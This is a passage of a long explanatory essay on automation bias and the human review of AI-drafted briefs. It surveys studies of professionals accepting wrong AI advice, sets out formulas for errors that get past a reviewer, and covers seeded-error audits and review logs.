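Professionals might be better at resisting wrong advice, especially if they know how language models fail. Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in what such models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with ChatGPT's recommendations and conventional resources available. Half the physicians received the recommendations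 unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases.

Three assessors scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians with unaltered advice averaged 84.9 percent and those with flawed advice 73.3 percent, a gap of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. The first group named the right diagnosis first in 90.5 percent of cases and the second in 76.1 percent. These averages cover all six cases, but the flawed advice had planted errors in only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the adjusted gap on the cases with errors was about 28 points.

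Consulting the AI was optional, and about 70 percent of both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician. Training evidently didn't fully protect these physicians from the effect of wrong advice. Sánchez points out that the trial included no untrained physicians for comparison, so training may still have helped. The same researchers have since run a second trial, on nudges that might reduce the effect.

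The trial also had no group working without AI, so part of the gap could come from losing correct advice rather than from believing wrong advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) separated these two effects. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. In the others, it ran unseen, so the researchers knew what it would have suggested. The assistant made its mistakes without the researchers prompting it to.

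When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8 percent of the time. Doctors who couldn't see it still gave that diagnosis 38.8 percent of the time, because the cases were difficult and misled both people and software. Only the 17-point difference can count as overreliance, and it was not statistically significant. Overall, doctors listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6 percent of consultations with the assistant and 62.3 percent without it. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

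Wrong advice can also mislead people when they think it comes from a human. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, physicians received the same wrong advice attributed either to an AI or to a human expert, and it lowered their accuracy by a similar amount. A firm that went back to having junior staff write its briefs would still have to worry about readers accepting errors in them.

In the medical experiment closest to reviewing a brief, Biro and colleagues (2025) asked primary care doctors to review AI-drafted replies that would go to patients under the doctors' own names. Some of the drafts contained errors. The doctors sent between 35 and 45 percent of the erroneous drafts unedited, according to a summary by Epocrates, a medical reference service. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that they missed two-thirds of the erroneous drafts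 on average. Still, 75 percent of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

Reviewers have done much better with notes made by speech recognition. *For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in these notes from 63.6 percent to 7.8 percent. Clinicians who dictate a note know what they said, and transcription errors often look wrong, whereas a language model's errors are usually fluent. The paper adds that omissions may be harder to spot than wrong statements.

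### The trial in which doctors read a report first

Experiments with planted errors show what can go wrong, but not how a brief works in ordinary use. The best evidence on that comes from *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial at two hospitals in western China with 2,069 patients (or the relatives accompanying them) and 111 specialists from 24 disciplines.

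Patients in two of the three groups spent about three and a half minutes with a chatbot called PreA before seeing a specialist. PreA asked about their symptoms and history and wrote a referral report with a summary, suggested tests, one to three possible diagnoses and treatment recommendations. The specialist read the report just before the consultation. For the third group, the specialist saw only the patient's age and sex. Having a medical assistant help patients use the chatbot made no significant difference, so the main comparison is between patients who used PreA by themselves and those who didn't use it.

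Specialists spent an average of 15 seconds on a PreA report. Their consultations then lasted 3.14 minutes instead of 4.41, a reduction of 28.7 percent. Patients rated ease of communication at 3.99 out of 5, compared with 3.44. Specialists rated the reports' value for coordinating care at 3.69, compared with 1.73 for a sheet with only age and sex. Such a sheet is easy to improve on, but the shorter consultations and the patients' ratings also favor the reports. These benefits are substantial for a hospital with long queues.

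Tao and colleagues also looked for signs that the doctors had adopted the AI's conclusions uncritically. They trained a program to distinguish 576 notes written after a PreA report from 300 written without one. It scored 0.57 on F1, a measure that combines the share of PreA notes it found with the share of its PreA labels that were correct. Random guessing would score about the same on that mix of notes. The two groups of notes also didn't differ significantly in the numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments they contained. Tao and colleagues call this compelling evidence against direct adoption of the AI's content.

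The classifier's failure to tell the two sets of notes apart is good evidence that the reports didn't change the doctors' notes wholesale. But the researchers had designed the trial to prevent copying by showing the report on the patient's phone, from which doctors couldn't paste text. And a doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis writes it up in the same style as a right one. If 3 percent of the reports contained a serious error and every doctor believed it, about 17 of the 576 notes would be wrong. A classifier looking for a general difference between the two sets would have little chance of detecting them.

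Comparing PreA's reports with the specialists' notes also doesn't show whether doctors agreed because PreA was right or because they had just read its opinion. The notes agreed with PreA on 66.7 percent of diagnoses, and across history, diagnosis and tests they disagreed in 2.8 to 5.7 percent of cases. In the remaining cases, roughly a quarter to a third, the doctor's note was missing. Where there was a note, doctors agreed with the report more than nine times in ten. Independent experts rated PreA's reports higher than the doctors' notes, but this result covers only cases where the two agreed or the note was blank. It leaves out the disagreements, which are most likely to reveal a mistake.

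Tao and colleagues planted no errors, so the trial can't show what happens when a report is wrong. That would have required an independent diagnosis for each patient, or some reports with known mistakes, which would be hard to justify with real patients. The specialists had an advantage over the people in most experiments because the patient was in front of them and could correct a wrong history. The adviser has this advantage too if she asks the couple about what she has read instead of acting on it.

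Records from other hospitals show that many professionals don't automatically accept AI text. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals in New York used the AI's draft replies to patients only 19.4 percent of the time. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports low use in other live pilots too, with clinicians editing nearly every draft they did use. These findings contrast with the unedited drafts in Biro and colleagues' experiment. But a doctor who dislikes a draft can easily write her own reply, whereas discarding a brief means going back to the files. Professionals can also decline to use a text without finding the errors in it.

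### When deferring is reasonable

Participants in Shaw and Nave's experiments deferred to the AI both when it was wrong and when it was right, and deferring when it was right raised their accuracy by 25 points. Even with an AI that was wrong about half the time, they mostly did better than without one. Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of the business school where Shaw and Nave work, sums up the results as "the danger wasn't AI. It was deference to AI," which leaves out these gains.

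| Shaw and Nave's experiments | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with an AI wrong about half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 46% | 51% |
| Study 2, no time limit | 47% | 52% |
| Study 2, 30 seconds per question | 33% | 39% |
| Study 3, no pay or feedback | 42% | 50% |
| Study 3, pay and feedback | 64% | 63% |

In Study 1, correct AI answers raised accuracy more than wrong ones lowered it. If those two effects stayed the same at other error rates, access to the AI would have helped on average as long as fewer than about 64 percent of its answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave write that "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, isn't inherently irrational, and that deferring to a statistically better system may even be optimal.

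People can also defer too little. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors worked through difficult cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The doctors with access would probably have done better if they had copied its answers, though the trial didn't establish why they hadn't benefited from it.

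Outside the laboratory, the AI advice people follow is usually at least harmless. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships, about 75 percent later reported following its advice. A review of flagged messages found that 0.09 percent of everything the model wrote was potentially harmful, and a filter stopped those messages from reaching anyone. Following the advice brought no more lasting improvement in well-being than chatting about hobbies.

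Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their experiments rule out this defence because their AI was nearly always wrong, so deferring to it can't have been sensible delegation. That doesn't quite follow. What is reasonable depends on what people could have known, and the procedure gave them no feedback showing that this AI was failing. Someone who finds chatbots usually right in daily life might reasonably trust one about a film. The experiments do show how harmful misplaced trust can be, and that people were willing to trust an answer enough to stop saying "I don't know".

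For someone with a brief, the argument turns on the alternative. Participants in these experiments mostly had to choose between the AI's answer and their own guess, but the adviser can open the custodian's statement. A check is worth making when

*chance the claim is wrong × chance the check reveals it × cost of acting on the error > cost of the check*

Suppose that 3 percent of claims like this one are wrong, that the statement would always reveal the error, and that opening it takes three minutes of the adviser's time, worth $10. Checking is worthwhile if acting on the error would cost more than about $333. A wrong balance that leads her to recommend selling shares could easily cost the couple that much in tax. Getting the grandchild's starting year wrong would probably only embarrass her briefly, so she can reasonably leave it unchecked.

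By this standard, leaving most of a brief unchecked can be rational. Trusting every claim equally is much harder to defend, and people in the experiments came close to doing that. In Study 1, they followed right answers only 13 points more often than wrong ones. In Study 3, where Shaw and Nave measured confidence after each question, people were about as confident when the AI was wrong as when it was right. The adviser's choice also affects the couple, who pay the tax if she saves the three minutes and misses an error.

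### How far the results apply to briefs

The AI's error rates in these experiments were very high. It was wrong on 30 percent of Dratsch's later images, about half of Shaw and Nave's questions, half of the cases in the flawed-advice group of Qazi's trial, and nearly all of Marcoccia's questions. In *What's Going On With Me*, researchers had GPT-4, now an old model, rewrite hospital discharge letters for patients, and 31 of 860 sentences (3.6 percent) were medically wrong. The total harm from a current product should therefore be far smaller than the experiments might suggest.

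But on Parasuraman and Manzey's account, a lower error rate should make each remaining error harder to notice, because people watch a machine less when it seldom fails. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people give up saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually correct. Until someone does, the experiments can't show what share of errors readers of a good brief would miss, or even whether they would miss a larger or smaller share than the participants did.

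Another reason for caution is that the AI in Shaw and Nave's puzzles recommended tempting wrong answers that people were already inclined to give, which would exaggerate how often they followed its advice. That can't explain the film experiments, because few people can have had a strong intuition about the colour of a cartoon turtle. Errors in a brief can also be plausible. For example, a retired man who is uneasy about shares is easy to believe in, so a reader with no reason to doubt the description will read on.

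Few of the experiments measured what happens when someone opens a source. Shaw and Nave told online participants not to use outside help, and Marcoccia and colleagues didn't track it. The results therefore apply best to claims that a user reads without checking the source. Comparing a balance with the custodian's statement is easier than solving a puzzle or making a diagnosis, and people who do it will probably find many more errors than these participants did. Sánchez suggests, as an untested hypothesis, that AI helps most where a person can check its output with little effort. A radiologist can look again at a marked spot on an image, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one.

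People often accept a fluent wrong claim when they don't already know the answer. Despite the differences between the experiments, this finding recurs in enough settings to rely on, including puzzles, film trivia, mammograms and draft messages, among both the public and professionals. A planner should therefore expect a reviewer to catch few errors in a brief about an unfamiliar client if the reviewer hasn't opened a source.

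Expertise, training and incentives don't fully prevent people from accepting wrong advice. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. Pay and feedback together doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong answers. The only evidence on AI training is Qazi's finding that trained physicians were still misled. A firm can reasonably assign its most experienced people to the briefs where an error would do serious harm, but it shouldn't rely on their experience alone to catch errors.

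A reader's confidence is weak evidence that a brief is right. In Study 3, each extra 10 points of confidence went with 22 percent higher odds of a correct answer, but access to the AI raised confidence whether or not the AI was right. If an adviser tells her manager she is happy with a brief, he therefore learns very little about whether it gives the correct balance for the joint account.

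## Estimating and testing how many errors get past the reviewer

The adviser's manager doesn't have to rely on how she feels about a brief. He can estimate how many wrong claims it still contains when she starts the call:

*residual errors = claims × error rate × (1 − catch rate)*

The catch rate is the share of all wrong claims that her review stops. To stop one, she has to check the claim and also recognise that it is wrong, so

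*catch rate = checking rate × detection rate*

Suppose, for illustration, that a brief contains 40 claims and that 5 percent of such claims are wrong. On average, it contains two errors. If the adviser checks ten claims (a checking rate of 0.25) and recognises 80 percent of the errors among them, her catch rate is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. That leaves an average of 2 × (1 − 0.20) = 1.6 errors.

The manager may care more about the chance that at least one error survives. Each claim has a 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04 chance of being wrong and getting past her. If errors occur independently, the chance that no error gets past her in a brief of 40 claims is 0.96 to the power of 40, or about 20 percent. At least one error therefore survives in about 80 percent of briefs.

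| Situation (40 claims) | Error rate | Catch rate | Residual errors | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She checks 2 claims | 5% | 0.04 | 1.92 | 86% |
| She checks 10 claims | 5% | 0.20 | 1.6 | 80% |
| She checks 21 claims | 5% | 0.42 | 1.16 | 69% |
| She checks 10 claims, and the model makes half as many errors | 2.5% | 0.20 | 0.8 | 55% |

The first row is closest to ordinary use, where a planner can expect people to look up about one claim in 20. The catch rate of 0.20 matches how often participants in Shaw and Nave's third study rejected wrong advice without pay and feedback, and 0.42 matches how often they rejected it with both.

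Going from 10 checks to 21 removes 0.44 errors, while halving the model's error rate removes 0.8. The adviser would have to check 30 of the 40 claims to get the same result from review alone. So a firm whose staff check little should first try to reduce the number of errors in the brief, for example by connecting the right accounts. It can also cut the brief to 20 claims, which reduces residual errors as much as halving the error rate, though a shorter brief may omit something the adviser needs.

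A firm whose reviewers already catch 80 percent of errors can halve the number that get past them by raising the catch rate to 90 percent. This may be easier than getting a model that makes half as many mistakes.

### When a check is worth its cost

Each lookup in the example has a 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 chance of catching an error, so the adviser makes 25 lookups for every error she catches. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the errors would do. If acting on an error would waste 60 minutes, a check saves her 0.05 × 0.8 × 60 = 2.4 minutes on average, so it is worthwhile if it takes less time than that. A three-minute search through the custodian's website takes too long for an average claim, but it is worthwhile if she thinks the claim has a 10 percent chance of being wrong (4.8 minutes saved) or if an error could waste a working day (19 minutes saved). If a link cuts the search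 to 30 seconds, checking is worthwhile even when only about 1 percent of such claims are wrong.

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) extends this reasoning from one claim to a whole draft. In his model, a reviewer searches a draft that may contain one important defect. The chance of having found it rises with time, but each extra minute adds less. Suppose that finding a defect takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and leaving it in takes up 600 minutes later. The reviewer should then not check drafts at all if fewer than about 0.85 percent of them are defective.

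Above that threshold, a reviewer in the model who knows the error rate and minimises total cost will let defects through in 0.85 percent of drafts, whether the AI gets 30 percent or 3 percent of them wrong. As the drafts improve, she spends less time on each, and the two effects cancel out. Better AI therefore makes her faster without making the finished work more accurate. Making defects easier to find does improve accuracy, because it lowers the threshold.

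The result depends on the reviewer counting all the harm an error does. The adviser may ignore the part that falls on the couple, in which case she would stop checking sooner.

The reviewer may also misjudge the AI's error rate. Lijo calculates that if she believes the AI is ten times as reliable as it is, she can spend about 12 fewer minutes on each task but still lose 33.5 minutes overall, once someone has dealt with the extra errors. If she underestimates its reliability by the same factor, she loses only about seven minutes.

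He tested part of the model by having an AI reviewer check AI-written briefs containing nine figures each. When he told the reviewer that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer figures per brief than when it had the true rate, and the share of briefs in which it let a wrong figure through rose from zero to 22.5 percent. The experiment involved no people, so it shows only that one AI reviewer given explicit costs behaved roughly as the model predicts.

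### Errors that don't behave like averages

In real briefs, some claims are more likely to be wrong than others, and some errors are more likely to be caught. The residual-error formula doesn't account for either difference.

Errors cluster because software and people reuse wrong information. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents on long tasks, distinguishes contamination, in which an agent keeps and reuses a wrong intermediate result, from a cascade, in which one error influences several later steps. In the couple's brief, counting one account twice would make four claims wrong: their total savings, the proportion held in shares, the return and the suggested move into bonds.

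Suppose that errors always come in fours like this. Briefs still average two errors, but only about 39 percent contain any. With a catch rate of 0.20 per claim, the adviser has a 59 percent chance of noticing at least one error in a group of four. If she then traces it to the double-counted account and fixes all four, errors survive in only about 18 percent of briefs, instead of 80. If she corrects only the number she noticed, the other three remain. The benefit of checking therefore depends heavily on whether she looks for the cause of the error.

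People are also least likely to check errors that look plausible. An adviser will look up a balance of $4 million for a couple she thinks has $400,000, but not a balance of $421,000 that should be $412,000. If most of the model's errors are plausible ones, she could check a quarter of all claims but far fewer than a quarter of the wrong ones.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) provides some evidence from 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, 76 of which it had got wrong. Showing people the model's two leading answers raised their accuracy well above the unaided level where the model was right, but produced no meaningful gain where it was wrong. People who saw the model's output adopted its wrong answers more often than not. Sending uncertain items to a human therefore helped least where the model had failed.

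A diligent reviewer can also miss an error by using checks that can't reveal it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They felt confident while missing defects that produced no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence about the particular fault. Adding up the figures in the couple's brief is a similar check, since the total will be correct even if one of the accounts belongs to someone else.

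The formula counts only the claims that are present, so it leaves out omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. Together the systems found 93. All seven they missed were omissions, where he had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. People may do better than these systems, but a manager should still estimate omissions separately from wrong claims.

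### Whether better models get less careful readers

People miss a target more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, in which Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of displays containing a target from 50 percent to 1 percent. The share of targets that people missed rose from 7 to 30 percent.

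Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, found the effect among specialists at work. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms into the normal workload of 14 breast radiologists at an American hospital. Half showed cancers that biopsies confirmed, either at the time or later. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3 to 1 percent, and no radiologist reported recognising an added case. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer.

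The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in the clinic and 12 percent of the same cancers in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six laboratory readers, and each of the other eight was found by at least one. The two settings differed in more than prevalence, but Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where they thought they were reading images of real patients.

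People seem to require more evidence before reporting a target when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that people were much less willing to say a target was present when targets were rare, but found no reliable change in how well they could tell targets from other items. The drop in willingness was not reliably smaller for professionals than for novices. Larger studies found smaller drops, so the true effect may be smaller than the published average.

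According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, baggage searchers look at fewer objects when targets are rare. A reader of briefs who behaved the same way would open fewer sources as errors became rarer, and would also be more reluctant to call a discrepancy an error.

The findings come mostly from images, where people have to answer "present" or "absent" each time. A person reading a brief doesn't have to answer anything, so she can stop checking altogether. But Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after each decision whether they had been right, and in several of the studies they review, the effect disappeared without such feedback. The adviser rarely learns that a claim she accepted was correct, which may weaken the effect for her, though the radiologists' misses in the clinic suggest that it can persist.

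People probably do read a better model's output less carefully, but this doesn't mean that more errors get through. At the miss rates in Wolfe's experiment, people would miss 35 of the 500 targets in 1,000 displays at 50 percent prevalence, and three of the ten targets at 1 percent prevalence. The miss rate quadrupled, but the number of missed targets fell by more than 90 percent.

The adviser who catches only 20 percent of errors would produce better briefs with a model that makes half as many errors, even if she stopped checking completely. Her briefs would contain one error on average instead of 1.6. A firm with excellent reviewers has more reason to worry that a better model will make them less careful. If they catch 90 percent of two errors, 0.2 remain. If the model makes half as many errors but they catch only 70 percent, 0.3 remain, so the final briefs contain more errors than before.

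Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that mistakes become harder to detect as models grow more capable, because the output is more convincing. If so, the detection rate could fall even among reviewers who check as much as before.

Researchers have had little success in getting people to find rare targets more often. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists failed attempts, including delaying people's responses and using eye tracking to show them which parts of a display they hadn't looked at. Rewards help somewhat, according to *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, but less than making the target more common.

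Adding reviewers can even let more errors through. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed data from students who looked for cancerous cells among images of white blood cells. When 10 percent of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51 percent of the cancerous ones, and a majority vote of seven students missed more. Voting amplifies whatever most people do, so it helps only when most people are right. A firm that asks several colleagues to review a brief should act on any well-founded objection, even from one person, rather than take a vote.

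### Measuring the error rate and the catch rate

The manager can estimate the error rate for the formula from an audit, in which someone with enough time checks every claim in a random sample of briefs against its source. If the auditor finds 40 wrong claims among the 800 in 20 briefs, the estimated rate is 5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3.7 to 6.7 percent. The interval should be wider if errors cluster within briefs.

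Auditors miss errors too. Having a second auditor work independently makes it possible to estimate how many, using the capture-recapture method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose the first auditor finds 32 errors and the second finds 30, of which 24 are the same. The second auditor found three-quarters of the errors the first did (24 of 32), so her 30 are probably about three-quarters of all the errors, which puts the total at about 40. Together they found 38, so about two remain. The true number remaining is likely to be higher, because both auditors tend to miss the same subtle errors.

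To measure the catch rate, the manager can put known mistakes, called seeded errors, in the briefs and count how many the readers find. Readers need a way to report them, such as a button beside each claim, because an adviser who notices a wrong birthday and ignores it has caught the error but left no record of it.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test design that could be reused here, although its reviewers were AI systems. For each scientific paper, the researchers made one clean copy and three copies with up to four errors each, at most one from each of four types. Each error was subtle, clear or blatant, and every type appeared at every level across the three copies. No copy had enough errors to look unusual. For briefs, the types might be wrong figures, wrong dates, views attributed to the wrong person and omissions.

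The clean copies measure false alarms, which are correct claims that a reader flags as wrong. Without clean copies, a reader who flagged every claim would get a perfect score. Suppose advisers flag 12 of the 1,200 claims in 30 clean briefs, a false alarm rate of 1 percent. If a training course raises their catch rate from 40 to 60 percent but also raises their false alarms to 120, it has mainly made them more suspicious.

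False alarms matter more as the model improves. With a catch rate of 0.40, an adviser reading 40 claims with a 5 percent error rate makes about 0.8 correct flags and 0.4 false ones, so two flags in three are correct. If the error rate drops to 0.5 percent and she reviews the same way, only about one flag in six is correct, and she may reasonably conclude that flagging isn't worth the trouble.

A firm can also check whether the flags on its real briefs are correct. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used both methods to assess an AI program that looks for mistakes in published papers. The researchers injected 90 mistakes into 15 papers and counted how many the program found. Separately, people examined the program's flags in 60 unaltered papers and counted how many were real mistakes.

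Seeded errors are useful only if they resemble the model's own. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), human raters examined 50 contradictions that a language model had inserted into papers, and found that 34 percent didn't fit with the neighbouring sentences. A reviewer could notice these without checking any facts. If the manager seeds a wrong balance in the couple's brief, the total and the percentages that depend on it should therefore be changed to match, unless the purpose is to test whether the adviser notices an inconsistency. The audit is a good source of seeds, because the manager can reuse errors the model made.

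Seeds should also be infrequent, or they will make readers more alert than usual. In the 5 percent example, one seed in every ten briefs adds one error to the model's own 20. At that rate, an office with 20 advisers who each read three briefs a day could place 60 seeds in ten working days. If the model is wrong only 0.5 percent of the time, the same rate would raise the number of errors by half, so the manager should seed fewer briefs.

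The reason to seed briefs with errors is to measure how many the reviewer misses. Seeding may also improve review, but the evidence is mixed. Becker and colleagues found that mixing known targets into a search task reduced misses of the real ones, but mostly when the two looked alike. In a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, Epping and colleagues raised the share of cancerous cells from 20 to 50 percent among the practice items that gave feedback, and kept it at 20 percent in the main task. People then missed fewer cancerous cells in the main task. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* states in its title that inserting such test cases "does not improve sensitivity over double screening", in which two people read each image.

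### How much 60 seeded errors can tell a manager

Suppose advisers find 24 of the 60 seeded errors, a catch rate of 40 percent. The manager wants to know how much chance may have affected this rate. The standard error is the square root of 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 60, or about 6.3 percentage points, and a rough 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the catch rate. The Wilson method, which works better in small samples, gives an interval of about 29 to 53 percent.

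Each brief arrives with two errors, so between about 0.9 and 1.4 remain after review, with a best estimate of 1.2. The manager can conclude that review removes about half of the errors at best, but the estimate is too imprecise for comparing two versions of a product. If advisers using a new version found 33 of 60 seeds, or 55 percent, the difference could still be due to chance. He would need roughly 170 seeds in each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement of that size.

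The interval also assumes that the 60 results are independent. If six advisers saw ten seeds each, a careless adviser would account for many of the misses. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between results from the same adviser, the 60 seeds would provide about as much information as 32 independent ones, and the interval would widen to about 25 to 57 percent.

For the same reason, a manager can't fairly rank individuals on a few seeded errors. If an adviser finds four out of ten, the 95 percent confidence interval for their detection rate is 17 to 69 percent.

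The product's records can show where review fails. Say the advisers opened the source for 30 of the 60 altered claims and found 24 errors, all among those 30. Their checking rate is 50 percent and their detection rate is 80 percent, so the firm should first get them to open more sources. If they had opened all 60 and still found only 24, the firm should find out why the sources aren't helping. Perhaps a link leads to the top of a 90-page document.

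Seeded errors can't show whether the product is worth using, because that also depends on how much time it saves. Lijo proposes comparing work done with and without AI. After the workers finish, an independent auditor would count the errors in both sets without knowing which was which. If the tool saves 18 minutes per task and adds three errors per 100 tasks, it saves 600 minutes for each extra error. The tool is worth using if an error takes less than 600 minutes to put right.

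A firm may want to stop reviewing some kind of brief. If auditors find no defective drafts in a sample, the highest plausible defect rate (at 95 percent confidence) is about three divided by the sample size. To show that fewer than 0.85 percent of drafts are defective, the threshold in Lijo's example, they would have to audit 352 drafts and find no defects.

### Removing seeded errors before anyone acts on them

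Airports have long tested their baggage screeners this way. Threat image projection software inserts a stored X-ray picture of a gun or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. According to Becker and colleagues, a screener who reports it immediately sees a message that it was a test. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that under EU rules many airports retrain screeners with low scores, who must then pass a test before they resume work.

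Screeners at the airport in that study found 88 percent of the projected threats, but this may overstate how many real threats they would find. Fifty-one of the screeners rated 600 of the images and judged that 34 percent contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They saw these problems in 65 percent of the images of loose items in trays and 8 percent of the images of bags. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the system still serves its purpose.

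The precedent doesn't fully carry over to briefs. A screener who misses a projected gun puts nobody in danger, because there is no gun in the bag, but if the adviser misses a seeded claim that the husband has cancer, she believes it and may mention it to his wife.

Evans and her colleagues avoided this danger by giving the inserted mammograms fictitious patient names and numbers and blocking them from official reports. A radiologist who tried to enter a final abnormal report on one learned that it was a test. All 14 radiologists had consented to take part, and the hospital's ethics board had approved the study.

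A firm can do something similar with practice briefs about invented clients or about meetings that have already taken place. Nobody will act on these briefs, but the advisers will know they are being tested and may read more carefully. The difference between 12 and 30 percent of cancers missed suggests how much a known test can overstate reviewers' accuracy.

Seeding live briefs avoids that problem but needs stricter safeguards. The software should store the original text and prevent anyone from exporting, forwarding or saving the altered version to the client's record. It should reveal every seeded error when the adviser marks the brief as reviewed, or an hour before the meeting if she hasn't, and show the altered claim beside the correct one. She should have to acknowledge the corrections before she can open the final version. If she doesn't, a named colleague should phone her. If the colleague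 can't reach her, the firm should postpone the meeting or have someone else take it.

Even then, she may remember the false claim better than the correction. Some claims are therefore unsuitable for live tests, such as those about drug doses, allergies, court deadlines and the positions a company can't concede in a negotiation. Hospitals and law firms should test these with practice briefs, though the results will probably overstate how many errors reviewers catch. Staff should know that their employer plants errors, but not where, since someone who finds out by accident may stop trusting the corrections too.

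The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, suggests a related test in its audit guidance, *Human review*. To make sure that reviewers' input is meaningful, organisations can run "mystery shopping" exercises with deliberately misleading information. The guidance concerns AI decisions about people, but its advice to document the sample size and acceptable error rate before testing, and to give reviewers a manageable caseload, also suits the review of briefs.

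### Signs in the logs that nobody is reading

Seeded tests are run only occasionally, but most products record what users do every day. The best evidence on what declining review looks like in such records comes from programming. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews of code changes proposed by AI agents, made over about seven months by 400 people who reviewed such changes repeatedly.

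| | Reviewers' earliest reviews | Reviewers' latest reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. Approval of changes written by humans fell in the same projects over the same period, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. But the agents' code may have improved, and Yu and colleagues didn't measure its quality directly. They think habit explains the pattern better than justified trust, because reviewers with good reason to trust the code more should have kept inspecting it as closely. Lijo's model weakens that argument, because in it a sensible reviewer also inspects better drafts less.

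Elapsed time is a poor sign of how carefully someone reviewed a change. In the same study, the median time between an agent proposing a change and a person reviewing it rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half, probably because the changes sat in a queue. For briefs, the software should instead record how long the page was open and in use.

Very short review times are more informative than long ones. At 250 words a minute, an 800-word brief takes just over three minutes to read, so someone who approves it after 20 seconds hasn't read it. Other warning signs are several approvals within one minute, an approval from someone who never scrolled to the second page, and an approval time-stamped after the meeting began. Taking the same time over every brief, whatever its length, is also suspicious.

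Yu and colleagues recommend that firms look into long runs of approvals by the same person. A run is more suspicious when the model's error rate is higher. Suppose an adviser approves ten briefs of 40 claims each without correcting anything, and 5 percent of claims are wrong. The chance of such a run would be about 3 in 10,000 if she were catching 40 percent of the errors, and 45 percent if she were catching 4 percent. The run is strong evidence that she isn't checking much, although the evidence would be somewhat weaker if the errors were clustered.

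If the model were wrong only 0.5 percent of the time, a careful adviser who catches 40 percent of errors would also have a 45 percent chance of correcting nothing in ten briefs. The manager could no longer use corrections to tell her from a careless colleague. As models improve, he will learn less from the logs and need seeded errors more.

A careful reader can also look careless in the logs. An adviser who knows the couple well may verify half the brief from memory, and one who prints it may check every line with a pen. A manager should use suspicious patterns to decide whose briefs to audit or seed with errors next, and shouldn't discipline anyone on the logs alone. If staff learn that the manager counts clicks, they can click every link without reading the sources.

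## Building the review step into the product

When tests show that advisers miss most errors, a firm can change the product so that checking takes less effort, or so that the adviser has to think before she reads on. Researchers have tested many such designs, with mixed results. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that most studies of overreliance used multiple-choice decisions with right and wrong answers, so their results apply only roughly to two pages of preparation notes about a retired couple.

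### When the brief arrives

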